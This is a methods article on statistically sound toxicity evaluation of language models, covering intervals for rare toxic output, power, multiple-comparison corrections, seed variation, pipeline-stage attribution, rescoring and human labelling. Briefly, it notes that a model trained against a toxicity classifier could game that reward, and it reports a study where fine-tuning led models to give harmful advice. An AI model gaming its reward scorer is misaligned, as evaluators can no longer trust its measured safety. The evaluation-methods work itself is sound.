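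The researchers set the tolerance to zero and used RealToxicityPrompts and Perspective API to compare three aligned models with versions whose safety training they had removed. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80 per cent of even the smallest changes within 2,000 samples. The test raised false alarms less than 5 per cent of the time when they compared each model with itself under new random seeds. It responds to any change in the distribution of scores, so a positive result doesn't show whether the model became more or less toxic.

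### Rare toxic output

The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues tested this interval in simulations with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. The bootstrap also did badly.

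For rare events, 1,000 prompts can be a small sample. If a model produces no toxic text in them, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and every bootstrap sample also contains zero toxic texts. At a true toxic rate of 0.2 per cent, this happens in about one test out of seven. A rate $\theta$ produces no toxic text in $N$ independent prompts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$, and setting that to 5 per cent gives an upper limit of about $3/N$, or 0.3 per cent for 1,000 prompts. If 25 continuations are drawn for each prompt and none is toxic, the limit lies somewhere between 0.3 per cent and the 0.012 per cent (3 in 25,000) that would apply if all the continuations were independent.

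When there are a few toxic texts, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With an observed rate $\hat p$ and $z=1.96$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2N}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}$$

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh et al., 2026) reports that, on 600 questions, a classifier flagged seven replies from the base model as toxic and three from the aligned one, and suggests that the training may bring modest safety benefits. The Wilson intervals are 0.6 to 2.4 per cent and 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. Both models answered the same questions, but the published counts don't show how many questions drew toxic replies from both. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.34 if none did, and 0.125 if all three of the aligned model's toxic replies were to questions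 that also drew one from the base model. Neither is close to significant. When the verdicts differ on fewer than six prompts, this test can't give a p-value below 0.05, even if every difference favours the same model.

### How many prompts a test needs

Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the 5 per cent significance level, Miller's formula gives

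$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{k}\right)$$

Miller's example overstates the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference, which is about 727 rather than 969. He assumes a correlation of 0.5 between two models with equal variances and says that pairing cuts the variance by a third, but under his formula it cuts the variance by half.

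The table applies the formula to toxic rates at temperature 0. It uses the same overlap as the worked example, in which five-sixths of the prompts that drew toxic output from the aligned model also drew toxic output from the base model.

| Toxic rates (base, aligned) | Prompts, paired | Prompts, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 6% | 290 | 720 |
| 2% and 1% | 1,040 | 2,320 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 10,500 | 23,500 |

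These numbers apply only to the scorer's output, and correcting its errors with human labels requires more data. At the rates in the last row, a test on the popular subset of 1,000 prompts would usually fail to detect a halving of toxicity.

### Testing many models and categories

A tester who runs 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level should expect one false positive even if the models do not differ. Beikzadeh and colleagues compared seven models in pairs with McNemar's test, making 21 comparisons for empathy and 21 for safety, each at the 5 per cent level. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.0012 for 42 tests. Most of their differences in empathy had p-values below 0.001, but some safety results reported only as below 0.01 might not meet that threshold.

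Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection against even one false positive. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. A researcher who is screening dozens of models and can tolerate a few false positives can use the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits their expected share among the significant results. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that combines such corrections with paired and clustered tests.

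Choosing an outcome after seeing the results raises the risk of a false positive, as running many tests does, even if only one test is reported. Perspective API returned six scores for each of Beikzadeh and colleagues' models. The aligned model's average was lower on four of them, including toxicity and insults, and slightly higher on profanity and threats. Naming the main score, threshold and group of prompts before the run prevents researchers from choosing whichever ones give the most flattering result.

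### Training seeds

All the intervals so far apply to one particular aligned model. A claim about a training method also has to account for variation between training seeds, which Fraser and colleagues found could be substantial. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering test, the pairs gave significantly different results more often than expected by chance, and on another, less often.

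For such a claim, the sample size is the number of trained models, however many prompts each one answers. If the true toxic rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, five training runs give a standard error of 0.45 points. With so few runs, the 95 per cent interval is wider than the usual two standard errors, at about plus or minus 1.2 points. Testing each model on 100,000 prompts instead of 10,000 would leave that interval almost unchanged.

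## Finding which stage produced a measured difference

A narrow confidence interval makes it unlikely that an alignment effect is due to chance, but the effect could still come from the chat template, the scorer or the choice of prompts rather than the training. To find out, a tester changes one stage of the pipeline, keeps the saved outputs of the other stages fixed, and measures how much the effect changes.

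In an invented example, a base model writes one continuation for each of 1,000 bare prompts and has a toxic rate of 12.0 per cent. Its aligned version writes one continuation for each of the same prompts inside a chat template and has a rate of 5.0 per cent. The tester wants to know what caused the drop of 7 percentage points.

### The same model twice, then new seeds

The tester first runs the base model through the pipeline twice, once with the base model's code and once with the aligned model's code but without the template. The true difference is zero, so any gap larger than sampling noise comes from the pipeline. This check can reveal a trimming rule that applies to only one model, or scores collected from two versions of a scorer. If the two runs use different random seeds and the within-prompt correlation is 0.3, the standard error of the gap is 1.2 points, so a gap of 2 points could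 be sampling noise. With 25 continuations per prompt, the standard error falls to about 0.24 points, and the check can detect much smaller gaps.

Richter and colleagues used self-comparisons to measure how often their sequential test raises false alarms. In one version of the experiment, it raised one false alarm in 24 repeats for Llama 3 and none for Mistral or Gemma. Twenty-four repeats are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since a test that raised no false alarms in 24 repeats could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 12 per cent.

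They used a second kind of self-comparison to decide how large a change should count. They ran Llama 3 on RealToxicityPrompts with its usual decoding settings and again with different ones, then measured the distance between the two sets of Perspective scores. This distance is the largest difference in average output that a small neural network can produce between the two sets. It was 0.0038 for the change of settings, and 0.076 between Llama 3 and a version tuned to refuse less. With 0.0038 as the tolerance, the test detected all five versions of Llama 3 tuned on unrelated tasks, such as translation and code description, in all 24 repeats. Tuning on these tasks therefore changed the scores more than the new decoding settings did.

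The tolerance of 0.0038 may be too strict, because the new settings partly offset each other. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 makes unlikely words more common, while lowering top-p from 0.9 to 0.7 removes many of them. Changing one setting at a time would show more clearly how much decoding matters.

Richter and colleagues also added random noise to the scores. The test then needed more samples to reach the same detection rate. They point out that the test also works with a scorer that consistently rates text too high or too low. This holds only if the error is the same for both models, because the test can't distinguish an error that differs between them from a real change in behaviour.

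Next, the tester repeats the full comparison of the base and aligned models with new seeds. In the example, sampling alone gives each estimate of the effect a standard error of about 1 point, so one run might show a drop of 6 points and the next a drop of 8. If repeated runs differ by much more than this, something besides sampling is changing between them, such as a hosted model or its settings.

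### Crossing models with prompt formats

The tester then runs the aligned model on the bare prompts and measures a toxic rate of 8.5 per cent. With both models on bare prompts, the drop is 3.5 points. Adding the template lowers the aligned model's rate by another 3.5 points, so the template accounts for half of the original 7-point drop.

That half is an error if a paper attributes the whole drop to preference training, because the template would have been there without that training. A company comparing its chat product with the raw base model can count that half as part of the effect, since its users always get the template. Even then, the drop is weak evidence about ordinary conversations unless the prompts resemble what users send.

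The split also depends on which of the two changes the tester makes first. Suppose the base model's toxic rate inside the template is 11.0 per cent.

| | Bare prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Aligned model | 8.5% | 5.0% |

If the tester changes the model first and then adds the template, each accounts for 3.5 points. If the tester adds the template first, it accounts for 1.0 point and the model for 6.0. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the template lowers toxicity by 3.5 points in the aligned model but by only 1.0 in the base model. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size is

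$$(p_{A,\text{chat}}-p_{B,\text{chat}})-(p_{A,\text{bare}}-p_{B,\text{bare}}) = -6.0-(-3.5) = -2.5 \text{ points}$$

where $p$ is the toxic rate, and $A$ and $B$ are the aligned and base models. These 2.5 points require both the training and the template, so they can't be assigned to either alone. Averaging over the two orders, a method known in game theory as the Shapley value, gives 4.75 points to the model and 2.25 to the template. This is tidy, but neither number describes a comparison that anyone could run, so it is better to publish all four rates.

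Interactions are also harder to measure than the total drop, because they combine four noisy rates. If the four runs were independent, the standard error of the interaction would be about 1.8 points, so an interaction of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. Using the same prompts in all four runs and drawing more continuations both reduce the standard error.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) crossed models with prompts in this way. The researchers measured toxicity after each stage of alignment on two groups of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, each with a benign and an adversarial system prompt. Toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fell after preference training, although the paper describes these changes as non-significant. The pattern was similar in all four conditions, whereas in Kini and colleagues' experiment the interaction between model and system prompt was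 large enough to reverse the result for s1.1-7B.

Length is another possible cause at the inference stage. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that a detoxified model wrote shorter continuations of toxic prompts and sometimes produced only an end marker, leaving the text empty. A tester can cut each stored continuation from the base model to the length of the aligned model's continuation of the same prompt, then rescore it. If the effect shrinks, part of the reduction came from shorter output. Users still see less abuse in that case, but the reduction could disappear in a product that requires long answers.

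### Rescoring the stored text

Applying a second scorer to the same continuations changes only the scorer. The two toxic rates needn't match, and the effect sizes needn't either, because a less accurate scorer shrinks every difference. The tester should check whether the effect keeps its sign and the models keep their order. Pozzobon and colleagues did this kind of check when they rescored HELM, using two versions of one scorer.

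The check is most important when a scorer was also used to train the model. *Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to make GPT-Neo-2.7B, a 2021 base model, less toxic. A hate-speech classifier supplied the reward, so the model could have learned to score well on that classifier without becoming less toxic. The main evaluation used a different classifier, which was built for Danish although the text was English.

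The researchers then generated new continuations of the same 500 prompts from every trained model and scored them with the reward classifier, the Danish one and two English classifiers trained on Jigsaw's comments. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with three methods that learn only from selected samples, and trained each with five seeds. When the selection aimed directly at a higher reward, two of the three methods ended with roughly a tenth of the ordinary method's toxicity on every classifier. The third, IIF, ended with about a quarter on the Danish classifier and about a tenth on the English ones.

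The advantage of selecting samples therefore held when the scorer changed, but the ranking of the three methods did not. With the English classifiers, the differences among the three were within noise. Smaller gaps also depended on how the researchers selected the samples. In one setup, the two methods other than IIF ended at 5.3 and 5.2 per cent, against 7.0 for ordinary training, but with a less compute-intensive approximation in the selection step they ended at 6.2 and 7.4.

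The four classifiers are also not fully independent, because two of them were trained on Jigsaw's labels. All four would probably give low toxicity scores to a model that had collapsed into harmless repetition, so swapping scorers can't replace a check for coherence.

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) rescored saved text instead of generating it again. Its method, TIDE, optimises each continuation against Perspective's scores, which partly explains why its output scores low on Perspective. The researchers therefore used Detoxify to rescore the same continuations of 1,199 challenging prompts, and compared TIDE with a rival method, RAD, at similar fluency. TIDE had the lower average maximum toxicity on all four models tested, and the researchers concluded that its gains transfer across scorers. The gap was 0.146 for Qwen3-4B but only 0.004 for Llama 3.1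 8B and 0.007 for GPT-2 Large, so the evidence of an advantage on those two is weak. Detoxify, like Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so a scorer trained on unrelated labels would have been a harder test.

Rescoring also protects a result against later changes in a hosted scorer. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) repeated its evaluation with an open-weight classifier for this reason and found the same relative results as with Perspective.

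### Sweeping the threshold

A threshold sweep uses the stored scores to recalculate both models' toxic rates at a series of thresholds. Both rates fall as the threshold rises, so the difference in points usually shrinks even when alignment removes the same share of toxic text at every level. Suppose that on bare prompts the base model's rate is 12.0 per cent and the aligned model's is 8.5 per cent at a threshold of 0.5, and that the rates are 3.0 and 2.1 per cent at 0.8. The difference shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.9, but it is about 30 per cent of the base model's rate at both thresholds. If both models had a rate of 3.0 per cent at 0.8, alignment would have removed only text scoring between 0.5 and 0.8.

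Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) ran a sweep that measured misalignment rather than toxicity in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They fine-tuned four open chat models on advice that is sound in one setting, such as telling scientists to keep their raw data. They then tested whether the models gave the same advice where it is harmful, for example about app users' private data. GPT-5.6 Luna rated each answer's misalignment from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored 70 or more.

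On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1 per cent. Varying the threshold from 50 to 90 changed the rates but not the before-and-after pattern for any of the four models or three subjects. Increases this large would be expected to persist across thresholds, so varying the threshold is more informative for small effects, such as the rise from 20.9 to 27.2 per cent for Llama-3-8B on questions about physical safety.

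A threshold sweep can't reveal a bias in the scorer, because every threshold uses the same scores. In one example from Bakman and colleagues, fine-tuning replaced a long numbered list with a short paragraph. If the judge was biased towards one of these styles, the bias could affect the results at every threshold, and only a second judge or human labels would reveal it.

### Reweighting the prompts

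The tester checks whether the effect depends on the mix of prompts by recalculating it with different weights for each group, such as Hawkins and colleagues' severe and random prompts. If the result changes, the original number may still be correct, but it applies only to the original mix.

Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, compare the severity of each reply with that of its prompt. Annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts covering hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and sent each one to either GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters off. People then labelled prompts and replies on the same scale from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity). The reply was less severe than the prompt in 61 per cent of pairs, equally severe in 36 per cent and more severe in 3 per cent.

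These shares depend heavily on the prompt mix, because a reply to a safe prompt can't be less severe than the prompt. Of the 447 pairs with no change, 364 were safe prompts with safe replies. Of the 854 harmful prompts, 763 (89 per cent) got a milder reply, 83 an equally severe one and eight a more severe one. The 89 per cent is a better summary because adding safe prompts doesn't change it. It still can't be attributed to alignment, because the study didn't include a base model, which might also write text milder than the prompt.

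Each prompt went to only one of the two models, so a difference in the raw rates of harmful replies could come from the prompts. The researchers therefore reweighted both sets to the same mix of prompt severities. The reweighted share of harmful replies was 11.8 per cent for GPT-4 and 11.2 per cent for GPT-5.1, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference of −3.7 to +5.1 percentage points. Reweighting corrects only for prompt severity, and the interval is too wide to rule out a large difference between the models.

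### Labelling a blind human sample

The last and most expensive check is human labeling. The tester draws random continuations from both models, shuffles them, and asks people to label their toxicity without knowing which model wrote each one. If the human labels show a much smaller drop in toxicity than the automated scores do, the scorer produced part of the measured drop.

The labels should come from the models' own text. Hu, Wei and Atluri tested a GPT-5 grader against their human labels, category by category. The grader found 92 per cent of the harmful labels on the prompts, which people had written, but only 48 per cent of those on the replies. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, fell from 82 to 23 per cent. Much of that fall occurred because harmful labels were rarer on the replies, at 3 per cent of labels compared with 17 per cent on the prompts. With the same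 error rates as on the prompts, precision would still have fallen to about 40 per cent.

The grader may instead have lost sensitivity because it had milder text to detect. Most of the harmful replies were of low severity, while most of the harmful prompts were of medium or high severity. This matters when comparing an aligned model with a base model, because the toxic text that remains after alignment may also be milder.

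Hu, Wei and Atluri then used a GPT-5 grader to label the replies of six models, including GPT-5 itself, to the same 600 public prompts. It marked 20.2 per cent of grok-4's replies as harmful and 8.0 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's. Paired tests found grok-4's rate significantly higher than that of each of the other five models. But the grader had wrongly flagged 233 of the 1,250 human-labelled replies, and nearly half of its errors on that set involved educational or explanatory text. The paper also reports that some flagged replies to the public prompts are faithful historical answers. Part of the gap could therefore reflect how often each model explains violent subjects in detail. A few hundred blind human labels for grok-4 and gpt-oss-120b would show how much of the 12-point gap is real.

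Confirming a smaller effect takes more human labels. In the invented example, if the scorer's rates are correct, about 250 labels per model give an 80 per cent chance of confirming the 7-point drop. The same chance of confirming the 3.5-point drop on bare prompts takes about 1,200 labels per model.

Early detoxification papers included human checks, but these were often small. *DExperts* (2021) collected 960 human comparisons with four baselines on 120 prompts, including 240 comparisons with plain GPT-2. People rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 more often than the reverse, by 10 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference could be as high as 6 points, depending on the number of ties. Welbl and colleagues made human ratings their primary measure and reported Perspective scores mainly for consistency with earlier work.

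### Error sources by stage

In the table, "shared" errors affect both models in the same way, and "one-sided" errors affect only one model, or one much more than the other.

| Stage | Source of error | Bias or noise | Shared or one-sided | Does more data help? | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt set | Mix differs from intended use | Bias | Shared, but changes the effect | No | Reweight by prompt group |
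| Prompt set | Luck in which prompts are included | Noise | Shared | Yes, more prompts | Interval calculated over prompts |
| Prompt set | Prompts kept because the base model failed on them | Bias | One-sided | No | New continuations from both models |
| Prompt set | Prompts leaked into training data | Bias | One-sided | No | New prompts from the same kind of source |
| Inference | Template or system prompt for one model only | Bias | One-sided | No | Cross models with formats |
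| Inference | Sampling luck | Noise | Separate for each model | Yes, more continuations or prompts | Self-comparison; new seeds |
| Inference | Shorter texts, blanks or dropped refusals | Bias | One-sided | No | Count every output; match lengths and rescore |
| Scoring | Same error rates for both models | Bias | Shared, but shrinks the effect | No | Human sample |
| Scoring | Different error rates for each model | Bias | One-sided | No | Blind human sample from both models |
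| Scoring | Scorer also used in training or steering | Bias | One-sided | No | Rescore with an unrelated scorer |
| Scoring | Scorer changed between runs | Bias | One-sided | No | Rescore all text on one version |
| Analysis | Result depends on one threshold | Bias | Either | No | Threshold sweep |
| Analysis | Continuations treated as independent | Interval too narrow | Both models | No | Bootstrap over prompts |
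| Training | Lucky training seed | Noise | One-sided | Only more training runs | Retrain with new seeds |

### The minimum record

Other researchers can repeat these checks only if a study publishes more than its averages. Stanford's AIMS lab publishes item-level results for 42 models on 2,006 items from RealToxicityPrompts. Item-level scores are enough to compute paired intervals and reweight the results, but rescoring also requires the text that was scored. Hu, Wei and Atluri couldn't release their human-labelled pairs, so outsiders can't check those labels. For the six-model test, they released the prompts, replies, grader labels and analysis code, so another team could add the human-labelled sample that the test lacks.

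At a minimum, a study should publish:

- every prompt, with an identifier, its source and its group;
- the exact input string for each model, including any template, system prompt or task instruction;
- model versions, numerical precision, software versions, decoding settings, length limit, stop rules and seeds;
- every continuation before and after trimming, including refusals and blanks;
- the scorer's name, version and date of use, the full text of any policy or judging prompt, and the raw score for each text;
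- the threshold, whether a score exactly on it counts as toxic, and the main metric, with a note of whether the researchers chose them before the run;
- the difference between the models on each prompt, with the code that turns these differences into the final estimate and its interval;
- each annotator's labels for the human sample, with the instructions and the method of selecting the texts;
- the results of the checks, including any that changed the size or sign of the effect.
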